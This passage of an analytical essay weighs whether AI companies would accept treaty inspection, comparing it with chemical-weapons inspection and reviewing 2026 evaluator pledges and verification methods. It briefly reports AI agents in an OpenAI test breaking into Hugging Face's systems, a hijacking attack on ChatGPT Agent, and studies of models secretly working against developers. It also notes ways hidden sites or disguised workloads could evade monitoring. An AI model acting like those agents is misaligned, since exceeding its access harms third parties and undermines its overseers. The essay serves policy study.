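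AI inspectors may also get more tempting job offers. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, a 2026 proposal by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari published by Uppsala University, puts the pay of nuclear and chemical inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year and that of senior engineers at frontier AI companies at $500,000 to $3 million. A competent AI inspector could therefore expect to earn several times as much by joining a company they had inspected, or its competitor. A secrecy agreement would help, and although the five-year term seemed short for a chemical process, it would probably outlast most AI secrets.

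### The cost of giving up the next model

The chemical treaty banned weapons that companies no longer sold, whereas a limit on frontier training would ban the next version of an AI developer's main product.

A lead over competitors is also worth a lot while it lasts. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If a six-month lead earns a company an extra $2 billion a month (an invented figure), a rival who steals the weights on the first day costs it up to $12 billion in profit, while a theft in the last month costs it at most $2 billion.

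Because these secrets are short-lived, one compromise would be to let inspectors see sensitive records only after a delay. But inspectors who learn of a banned run six months late can't prevent it. At the rate assumed above, 10,000 H100s would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in about three days. Daley argues that monitoring has to happen during training, because the company can copy a finished model.

Governments also have their own reasons to protect these secrets, which they seldom had with a chemical company's catalysts. A frontier model could be both a commercial product and a strategic asset, and Daley notes that one cluster of chips may serve customers, intelligence analysts and military programmes. A government might therefore refuse to let foreign inspectors in even if the developer was willing to admit them.

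### Reasons to accept

The main attraction for AI companies is that their competitors would have to stop racing too. A developer may think the race is dangerous or ruinously expensive but keep going because it expects the others to. Only a limit that binds all of them, and that each can trust, removes this reason to continue.

AI companies are few enough that inspecting them is conceivable. The chemical industry, by comparison, has more than 5,000 plants open to inspection. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the restricted research, so inspectors could interview a good share of them.

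But knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres covers only about 15 per cent of the chips. Satellites can reliably find sites above 10 megawatts. A 10-megawatt site holds roughly 10,000 H100s, 625 times as many as the draft treaty lets anyone keep unmonitored. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden sites is the first part of enforcement to fail as the amount of computing needed for a violation falls. Developers would worry too, since a rival with a hidden site could overtake them.

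An accident could make a good reputation more valuable to AI companies, as Bhopal did for chemical companies. Baker and colleagues suggest that a terrorist attack carried out with AI, or a near miss, might push even hostile governments to cooperate. Companies would then have much to gain from showing that they had nothing to hide. Until then, AI developers may be more like the drug companies, which had a good reputation to lose.

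Access to chips might matter more than reputation. Scher and colleagues propose denying AI chips and chip-making equipment to countries outside the agreement. Losing chips would be a more serious threat than the chemical treaty's trade penalties, and closer to the loss of fuel that West German nuclear firms risked. The threat would work best on developers in countries that import their chips. An American developer has less to fear, because the agreement could hardly take effect without the United States.

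Developers would also want a say in the rules, because the threshold and the method of counting could each decide whether a company's next model is legal. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve in two years what takes 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP now. A company with excellent researchers and few chips might therefore welcome a limit on computing and oppose one on research, while a company with many chips and weaker research might prefer the opposite.

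### The inequality for two AI developers

The earlier inequality compared a company's gains from trade, image and constraints on rivals (T, I and R) with the costs of compliance and leaks (C and p × L). For AI it needs another cost, F, the profit a company forgoes by not training its next model:

T + I + R > C + p × L + F

For the chemical companies, F was close to zero. The table applies the formula to a leading developer and a trailing one. All the numbers are invented and are in billions of dollars a year. R includes the customers a company keeps because no rival releases a better model, and the money it saves by not having to match one.

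| | Leading developer | Trailing developer |
|---|---|---|
| Markets and chips (T) | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Image (I) | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Rivals' constraint (R) | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| **Total gain** | **7.5** | **4.7** |
| Compliance (C) | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Chance of a leak (p) | 1 in 20 | 1 in 20 |
| Loss from a leak (L) | 12.0 | 4.0 |
| Expected loss (p × L) | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Forgone profit (F) | 10.0 | 3.0 |
| **Total cost** | **10.8** | **3.4** |

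The leading company loses $3.3 billion a year and the trailing company gains $1.3 billion. Daley likewise argues that a country that expects a lasting advantage from being first has little reason to join, while one that is behind may be glad to.

The leader would still resist even if its secrets were perfectly protected, because that would save it only $0.6 billion. The small chemical firm in the earlier example, by contrast, gained from the treaty once better rules made leaks less likely. The trailing company's support depends on R. If it expects some rivals to cheat, and so values the limits on them only half as much, its gains fall to $2.7 billion and it becomes an opponent.

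If the treaty requires only declarations and safety tests, F is zero, and we can set R to zero as well to be cautious. The leader then gains $1.5 billion and pays $0.8 billion, while the trailing company gains $0.7 billion and pays $0.4 billion. With these numbers, both companies could accept inspectors, and the leader's objection is to the ceiling.

Nobody knows the real values of F and R. If F were $6 billion, the leader would gain from the treaty too. But the example suggests that a developer's attitude to inspection depends heavily on what the inspectors enforce.

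### Checks that keep the secret

Researchers have proposed several AI equivalents of managed access, which lets a chemical plant satisfy inspectors without revealing a secret catalyst. The proposals differ in how much they reveal to inspectors and how close they are to working.

One of the simpler ideas needs no access to code. Scher and Thiergart suggest grouping chips into sets of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each set and very slow ones to the outside. Chips that train a large model together must constantly exchange updates to its weights. For a model with 100 billion weights at two bytes each, one full exchange is 200 gigabytes, which takes almost half an hour over a connection of one gigabit per second, and training needs many thousands of exchanges. Text requires far less data, so the same connection could easily carry answers to customers.

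Scher and Thiergart think this needs only minor changes to existing technology, along with physical access to check that nobody has added a cable. It would become less reliable if researchers found ways to train with fewer exchanges, which they are trying to do.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, have designed a device that sits on every data cable between a data centre and the outside world. It works as follows:

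1. The device turns each piece of traffic into a hash, a short code that works like a fingerprint. Changing one letter of the original changes the hash, and nobody can feasibly reconstruct the original from it.
2. Inspectors receive only the hashes. An optical splitter lets the company see everything that reaches them.
3. The company stores the originals.
4. Later, inspectors pick hashes at random. The company sends the matching originals to a secure facility, which repeats the computation and reports whether the results agree.

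If 1 record in 1,000 is false, 3,200 random checks have about a 96 per cent chance (1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰) of finding at least one false record. The inspectors never read a customer's question or see the model's weights.

Cankaya and colleagues have specified the device but not built it. They expect that building it would take a small team of engineers a few months. The rest of the system is harder. Someone must guard the building against other ways of getting data out, find any hidden data centres, and decide whether the declared work is legal. The secure facility must also be able to repeat AI computations exactly, which is difficult because the same model can give slightly different results each time.

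Storage would also be a burden. Services that send an answer one token (a word or part of one) at a time add around 200 bytes of packaging to each token. At a trillion tokens a day, the packaging alone would take up 200 terabytes daily. This figure is close to a worst case, since a service can send several tokens together. A company that had promised to delete its customers' data quickly would also have to change its terms.

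Zero-knowledge proofs could in principle reveal even less, because they show that a statement is true without disclosing anything else. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) explains that existing systems can prove that a particular model produced an output, that each step of a training run used the declared data and weights, or that the training had a certain property. The company first publishes a commitment, which fixes the weights without revealing them, and the proof refers to that commitment.

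The main obstacle is the amount of computation required. *Beyond Training* (2026) found no such product at any of the four vendors it examined, and estimates that frontier models would require orders of magnitude more computation than is commercially viable. Research continues, but the tests are still small. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) measures the computation needed for proofs about training on one 512-token sequence of synthetic data at a time, and adds up the measurements for separate operations to estimate the total for whole models.

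Power measurements are cheaper but less certain. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) relies on readings from one Nvidia H200. An inspector would have to judge thousands of chips whose owner might be disguising the work. Scher and Thiergart expected that classifying work this way would be difficult if a determined government resisted, but easier if inspectors could see the code for a while.

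Baker and colleagues judge that interviews, whistleblower programmes and national intelligence could provide some assurance with little preparation. They expect that a determined cheat could get around the technical checks until much more research is done. Scher and Thiergart also think most methods need years of development, but point out that physical inspection can often substitute for them. So a treaty signed soon would have to rely on the most intrusive methods, and the first companies to accept inspectors would have the least protection for their confidential information. Chemical companies didn't have this problem in 1993, because they could hide such information with measures as simple as putting a sheet over an instrument panel.

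### Chip makers and cloud companies

A chip maker has no model weights to lose, and its interests depend on which rules governments choose. Baker and colleagues noted in 2025 that the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to more than a dozen countries, which blocked harmless uses along with military ones. If sellers could prove how a buyer used the chips, governments might allow more sales. A chip maker could then want inspection for much the same reason American chemical companies did, because it hoped for looser export controls.

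Other rules would hurt the chip industry. Two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would cap chip production, and three would send inspectors into chip factories. These inspections would be easy to organise because the supply chain is narrow. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory they need, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced lithography machines. But each of these firms has valuable manufacturing secrets that inspections could expose. Chips with built-in monitoring could put design secrets at risk too, since inspectors may want to compare a scan of the finished chip with its design files to check that nobody has added a back door.

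Cloud companies rent out computing and are responsible for their customers' confidential data. Five of the eight proposals require reports on how customers use chips. A bank or hospital might take its work elsewhere if it thought foreign inspectors could read its files, so cloud companies have good reason to insist on methods like hashing. Cloud companies would also lose the business of training frontier models, though they would keep inference.

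A strict treaty could also bring large cloud companies new customers. If nobody may keep more than 16 H100s outside a monitored facility, many universities and small firms will find it easier to rent from a company that already has inspectors than to admit inspectors themselves. Nobody substantiated the suspicion that chemical inspections burdened smaller competitors, but a limit on H100s would burden them fairly directly.

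Some companies design chips, rent out computing power and train models, so these interests may conflict even within one company. An association of AI companies would probably find it harder to agree on inspections than CMA and CEFIC did.

### The OPCW as a model

Several researchers think the chemical treaty is a good precedent. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls it one of the strongest examples of a global ban, and argues that the treaty's methods work even when harmful uses are easy to conceal and hard to tell from legitimate ones. The inspection record doesn't support so strong a claim, because the OPCW rarely takes samples at industrial sites and has never carried out a challenge inspection. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) makes the narrower claim that controlling chips resembles controlling chemical weapon precursors. It also cites a comparison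 of nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering that found no perfect model for AI.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a new organisation modelled on the OPCW, especially in how it involves industry. Most of its work would be continuous remote monitoring of power supplies, chip exports and cloud services, backed by visits. Governments don't request challenge inspections, so an unusual reading would trigger one automatically. This would avoid the diplomatic problem of requesting one, but false alarms would burden companies. If 1 per cent of 1,000 sites had a false alarm each month, inspectors would make 120 unnecessary visits a year.

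Andersson Sundén and colleagues also describe where the comparison fails. Chemical weapons have changed little since 1997, but AI abilities change every 6 to 24 months, so inspection rules for AI would need constant revision. A company that accepted one set of rules couldn't be sure what it would have to show inspectors two years later.

In their database of 33 treaties, bilateral agreements used the parties' own inspectors 95 per cent of the time. If the first AI treaty were between the United States and China, an American developer might therefore have to admit Chinese government inspectors instead of international civil servants. The chemical industry's acceptance of OPCW inspectors would then be a poor guide to how the developer would react.

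*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) draws a lesson from the drug companies' lobbying against the biological weapons protocol and recommends inspecting only the largest clusters, with inspections designed to protect trade secrets. This would make a treaty easier for most companies to accept, but the smaller sites that worry Koopmanschap and Barten would go uninspected.

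In *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, Wasil (2024) draws on case studies he wrote with colleagues (*Governing dual-use technologies*, 2024) to argue that bodies like the OPCW can establish facts but depend on powerful states to act on them. A great power can protect an ally or leave an agreement. This reduces R for a developer, because the developer has less reason to believe that a foreign rival caught cheating would have to stop.

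In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Volpe make the most systematic case against an AI treaty. They sorted 24 military technologies by how easily an outsider can distinguish military from civilian uses, and by how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. When the uses are hard to distinguish, inspectors have to look closely. If the technology is also widely used, they learn a lot about other things in the process. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone", where any inspection good enough to catch cheating reveals too much.

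Their main example is anti-satellite weapons. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. In the late 1970s the Soviet Union asked that a proposed ban cover the American space shuttle, and the United States refused. By 1984 the Reagan administration was telling Congress that inspections would disclose too much about American space systems. The superpowers never agreed on a ban.

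Military and civilian chemicals were also hard to tell apart, and civilian industry used chemicals widely. Vaynman and Volpe think a treaty was possible because armies used chemical weapons only for narrow purposes, so inspectors would learn little about the rest of a country's forces. The wide commercial use led companies to press for limits on inspection to protect their trade secrets. Vaynman and Volpe predict that AI will spread through both the armed forces and the economy, and that attempts to control it will fail.

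Their prediction concerns military uses of AI, but inspectors don't need to identify those uses to enforce a ceiling on training. The ceiling applies to any sufficiently large run, whether the model will plan air strikes or write advertisements. Inspectors do need to tell training from inference and large runs from small ones, which is difficult but depends more on measurement than on judging intentions. Daley, who uses the same framework, places large computing clusters somewhere between easily monitored missile silos and biotechnology, which is hard to monitor.

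A ceiling makes the inspectors' job easier by banning civilian products along with military ones. The chemical treaty did not require companies to accept such a ban. An AI treaty that exempted commercial models would cost developers much less, but inspectors would then have to find out what each model was for, and Vaynman and Volpe's objection would fully apply.

Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments regulate how states use AI instead of what they build. Companies could then keep inspectors out of their laboratories and continue training larger models. But Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that governments could respond to a violation only after it had done its damage.

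## What AI companies have said and done about outside inspection

Until the summer of 2026, outside scrutiny of an AI company usually meant letting a few testers try a model before its release. In July, AI agents in a test run by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By the end of November, OpenAI and its main rival, Anthropic, had both promised to let evaluators work inside their offices, and six companies had signed a White House accord that includes external audits. Promises are easy to make, so the better evidence is what the companies have shown to outsiders and which laws they have supported or fought.

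### Statements and pledges

By late July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier," according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the signers thought the world lacked the tools to slow AI progress deliberately and wanted the American government to support an international effort to develop them. They asked for tools rather than inspectors, and their signatures don't commit their employers. That week, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had discussed the "need" to slow down. But according to Axios, no single laboratory could risk slowing down alone.

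In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a promise to pause development if it couldn't show that its safeguards were adequate. *The World Has Arms Control Regimes* (Sofi, 2026) quotes Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, who saw little sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a more specific offer on 12 September in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits on the pace of progress, and that democracies then negotiate with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to admitting evaluators, because the other steps depend on others. Even talks between American competitors would need an antitrust exemption.

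Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that evaluators would have a desk, a badge, company laptops and permissions like those of Anthropic's own risk teams. They could talk to staff directly and publish their conclusions without editorial control. Anthropic could remove sensitive information, but not a finding just because it disliked it. According to Nolan's *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (2026), the access was to be permanent. Amodei compared the evaluators to supervisors who work alongside a bank's employees, but this overstates their independence, because a bank can't choose or dismiss its supervisors.

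Altman soon promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators with employee-level access. Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, answered "Dario is right" but promised nothing, as Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted.

On 29 September executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI (Musk's renamed company) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, and have an independent board committee oversee the whole system. Each also agreed to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", as quoted in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

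The accord is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported, so nobody can punish a company that ignores it. It also establishes no common auditor and no single method of testing. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the companies will meet regularly to set the standards themselves. A company could therefore hire an auditor it likes to examine only what it wants examined. Mark Zuckerberg nevertheless presented the layers of auditing at the White House as a way to build public confidence, and the administration was considering giving them legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, saw a giant loophole in the deal and asked who audits the auditors. (She runs a firm that sells AI audits.)

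### What outsiders could see before the pledges

Several companies had let outsiders test their models for years. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a campaign group that grades AI companies on safety, that it had worked with the American and British governments' AI safety institutes and with private evaluators. It had given assessors early versions of its o3 model as well as the final release candidates.

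Such a test can help a developer improve its product, whereas an OPCW inspection confirming that a plant makes no sarin does not improve what the plant sells. In July 2025 the American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), looked for security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI found two previously unknown flaws and combined them with a trick that hijacks the agent, producing an attack that worked about half the time. Learning of serious flaws before criminals find them is worth money to the company.

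In June 2026 METR, a nonprofit evaluator, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR 2026). OpenAI gave METR a "railfree" version of the model and access to its raw reasoning, which ordinary users don't see, but kept a good deal of control over what METR could publish. METR worked under a standard secrecy agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published account. A legal department might need to check for trade secrets, but a communications department is usually more concerned with the company's reputation.

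After the Hugging Face attack, two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, went to OpenAI to find out what its agents had done. OpenAI first gave them two days and then invited them back twice, for six days in all. If all three were there throughout, that makes 18 inspector days, the same as the average for inspecting a Schedule 2 chemical plant in 2024.

The visit was also less thorough than 18 days suggests. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a more complete set of the agents' transcripts arrived only on the last visit, after the researchers had pointed out gaps. There was so much material that they had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's, as Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reported.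 (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright.)

OpenAI then redacted non-public information from the report. METR and Redwood also edited its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, but said nothing else that mattered to their conclusions was removed. They stood by their findings but admitted that their drafting and redaction choices were influenced by a fear of deterring other companies from inviting evaluators after serious incidents. OPCW inspectors don't have this worry because a chemical plant can't decline their next visit.

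### Anthropic's first evaluator

In September, Anthropic named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic pays Faculty directly and acknowledges that the standards for access, reporting and funding aren't settled, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic was also discussing trials with nonprofits that would use their own money.

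Accenture has other reasons to keep Anthropic happy. In December 2025 the two companies set up a joint business group, and Anthropic (2025) announced that about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained to use its Claude models. More than 200 researchers, including AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, have signed an open letter from evaluators that sets out minimum conditions for this kind of work. The letter calls for evaluators to have broad access, control over their findings and protection from retaliation. It also argues that nobody should do the job while doing other significant business with the company under review, a condition Accenture doesn't meet.

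Publication was the hardest point to settle. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what evaluators published, to protect their trade secrets. The companies also worried that evaluators would carry information to rivals. Safeguards under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two laboratories at once.

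Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, their conclusions and what they published, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms. If Faculty counts as a new firm, Anthropic may both pay it and approve its reports, which is hard to reconcile with the September pledge. OpenAI denied seeking approval over whole reports and said it only redacted confidential information.

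### OpenAI's four assessors

In September, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* on seven principles that OpenAI wanted outside assessors to follow. One was that the company should have time to fix problems before anyone published them. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named the four organisations that would start the assessments.

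Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months to find out whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice. METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which trains a model by trial and reward. Transluce has six weeks from early December to judge how good OpenAI's own safety tests are. Goodfire studies the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi thought this looked a lot like contract work.

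Apollo's team alone will put in about 500 working days (6 × 4 × 21 = 504). In the earlier example, an AI company had a 1 in 20 chance of a leak each year with the same number of working days. Depending on the task, assessors may see source code, training data, monitoring systems and saved versions of unreleased models, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

The pilot still falls short of what Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves each member of Transluce's team and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although OpenAI's internal agents carried out the attack on Hugging Face. The full findings go only to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's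 board, which oversees the company.

Apollo's team may speak freely only with employees on an approved list, and must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. The researcher Sydney Von Arx complained in HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read Slack, where employees message one another. OpenAI answered that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. It has agreed with Transluce to plan a second, broader assessment for early 2027.

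Some of these limits also exist under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets the host side reject inspectors and sit in on interviews. The larger difference is that the treaty lists what OPCW inspectors must establish, while OpenAI agreed on a separate scope with each assessor. According to thezvi, none of the four assessors will check whether the company follows its own safety commitments. OpenAI also acknowledged in a footnote that METR's scope is narrower than METR proposed.

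The terms are still better than METR's in June. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the gaps affect its conclusions. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and it takes no payment beyond computing and equipment. Refusing a request therefore does some harm to OpenAI's reputation but carries no other penalty.

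What employees feel free to tell the assessors may matter as much as the contracts. In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for breaking its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believed they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and that one said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this, and outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing the messages. Either way, an employee with something awkward to report has a reason to keep quiet.

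### Support for binding law

A company can end a voluntary arrangement when it becomes inconvenient. Supporting a law is a bigger concession, because the company would lose that option if the law passed.

Anthropic has backed transparency bills in California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315), according to The Decoder. California's law requires frontier developers to publish a document explaining how they manage severe risks, and New York's will add similar duties in 2027. Publishing such a document is closer to making a declaration under the Convention than to accepting an inspection, and Anthropic was already doing it.

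In June 2026 Amodei asked for much more in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He wanted compulsory testing by qualified third parties for dangers in cybersecurity and biological weapons, loss of human control, and the automation of AI research. A government agency could block a model or withdraw it from sale. He compared this to the Federal Aviation Administration's certification of aircraft. This is the most expensive offer in the record, because a developer whose model was blocked would again lose F, the forgone profit that was the main reason the leading developer opposed a treaty in the earlier example. However, rivals would face the same cost, and the offer costs Anthropic nothing until Congress acts.

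Anthropic also sent Congress a draft bill, which leaked in the autumn. The bill would have replaced significant parts of state law with federal rules. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, objected that it seemed to make it enormously hard for the government to block any company's AI system. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi found the draft stronger than a rival bill in some ways and weaker in others, and wasn't sure it was better than no law. If Calvin read it correctly, the draft gave the government much less power than Amodei had asked for in June.

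Amodei answered Calvin with a list of decisions that had cost Anthropic money, including support for SB 53, a delay to its Mythos model and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Most of the list shows that Anthropic is willing to lose sales, but not that it is willing to let outsiders look at its work. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) set out principles for legislation. According to thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei regarded them as a minimum and opposed broad federal pre-emption (overriding) of state law. His position is consistent with the leaked bill only if the bill's pre-emption was narrow, and its critics didn't think it was.

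### Opposition in politics and the courts

Other parts of the industry spent money to keep states from regulating AI. In October 2025 AI companies and Senator Ted Cruz were pushing for a federal law that would override state rules, as Transformer's *A deal not worth making* describes. Meta's political funds supported the push, as did Leading the Future, a set of funds whose backers include the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The campaign had failed to find 50 votes in the Senate, and in December the measure was dropped from the annual defence bill, according to Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*.

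This campaign was about state regulation in general, from child safety to copyright, so it is only indirect evidence about inspection. An override broad enough to succeed would also have removed state audit laws.

In July 2025, Meta refused to sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter promise, with some exceptions, to have independent outsiders evaluate their riskiest models. Signing was optional, so Meta faced no penalty for refusing, but it still has to obey the act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code.

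Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. In December 2025 it sued California over a different law, AB 2013, which requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. xAI argued that this would force it to reveal trade secrets and amounted to taking its property without compensation. The two decisions are fairly consistent, because a published summary is available to every competitor, while a tester who might learn something valuable can be bound to secrecy. The lawsuit is therefore better evidence that xAI guards its data than that it would refuse inspections.

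### Foreign inspectors

The treaty in the previous section would send in inspectors from abroad, so how companies respond to domestic auditors is an imperfect guide to how they would react. The closest voluntary case is OpenAI's agreement to let the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, test its models. OpenAI described the arrangement as a partnership with allied governments. The institute can't demand entry, and OpenAI can withdraw.

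American companies invited in Apollo and Faculty, which both began in London, so the evaluators' nationality doesn't seem to be the obstacle. But the companies chose these evaluators and can decide not to renew their contracts.

The European Union has stronger powers under its AI Act. The European Commission may demand documents from a developer, ask for access to source code, and evaluate the developer's model itself or through experts it appoints. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine companies that refuse. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with $50 billion in sales could be fined up to $1.5 billion. American developers accept these powers by selling in Europe, much as some American drug companies admitted British inspectors to sell medicines in Britain.

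| Arrangement | Who looks | What they may see | Who chooses them | Penalty for refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests before release | American and British institutes, private evaluators | Models, including some early versions | The company agrees to each | None |
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | Faculty first | As much as an employee, by the pledge; details unsettled | Anthropic | None |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors | Apollo, Goodfire, METR, Transluce | Selected models, records and staff | OpenAI | Assessors may report it |
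| White House accord | An external auditor or evaluator | Not specified | Each company | None |
| EU AI Act | The Commission or its experts | Documents, models, source code | The Commission | Fine of up to 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million |

No developer appears to have agreed to admit inspectors from an international body or a rival state. The OPCW wants AI companies to work with it on chemical risks, but as Sofi points out, it can't compel a company in San Francisco to show it anything. Amodei has proposed an eventual agreement with authoritarian governments to set a "speed limit" on AI systems that improve themselves, but he compared it to the SALT missile treaties, which the superpowers verified by satellite, without inspectors on the ground.

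Companies would also risk little by promising to accept such a treaty now, because neither the US nor the Chinese government is close to asking for one. President Trump has praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" and rejected a slowdown. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that China's *Global Times* called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

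### Why the companies might be doing this

The simplest explanation is that some executives mean what they say. Anthropic voluntarily offered evaluators a desk and a badge, and Amodei asked for a regulator that could block his own products when the White House wanted no regulator. The chemical associations did something similar in 1991 when they requested more inspection than governments would accept. OpenAI's November announcement is harder to explain this way, because OpenAI connected the assessments to its commitments under the accord and made them public in the same month that California sued it over 80 alleged losses of control, including the Hugging Face attack.

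A good reputation also matters a lot to these companies just now. One reading of Amodei's essay that Alberto lists is that it was marketing ahead of Anthropic's sale of shares to the public. Reputation matters in hiring too. Amodei has written that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them, and that those companies then become much more interested in those practices. Concern for reputation would help explain why Altman matched the pledge so quickly. It would also give companies a reason to announce access that sounds like a rival's and then negotiate weaker terms.

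The companies could instead be trying to settle the rules before a legislature does. They choose the evaluators, negotiate the scope and, under the accord, write the standards. Anthropic's draft bill would also have displaced some state law. But CMA, too, joined the chemical weapons negotiations early to limit what inspectors could do, and real inspections followed. A better sign of the companies' intent will be whether they support a law that lets someone else choose the auditor and penalizes companies that refuse an audit. Amodei's June essay comes close to supporting such a law, though the leaked bill seems to retreat from that position.

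There is less evidence that large developers want audits to burden small ones. The California and New York laws place their main duties on developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue, and Amodei has cited such thresholds as a way to spare smaller companies. Lawfare notes that startups dispute that the thresholds protect them from higher compliance costs. Audits could also be a heavy expense for a developer just above the threshold. If embedded evaluators cost $10 million a year (an invented figure), a company with $600 million in revenue would spend 1.7 per cent of it on them, while a company with $60 billion would spend less than 0.02 per cent.
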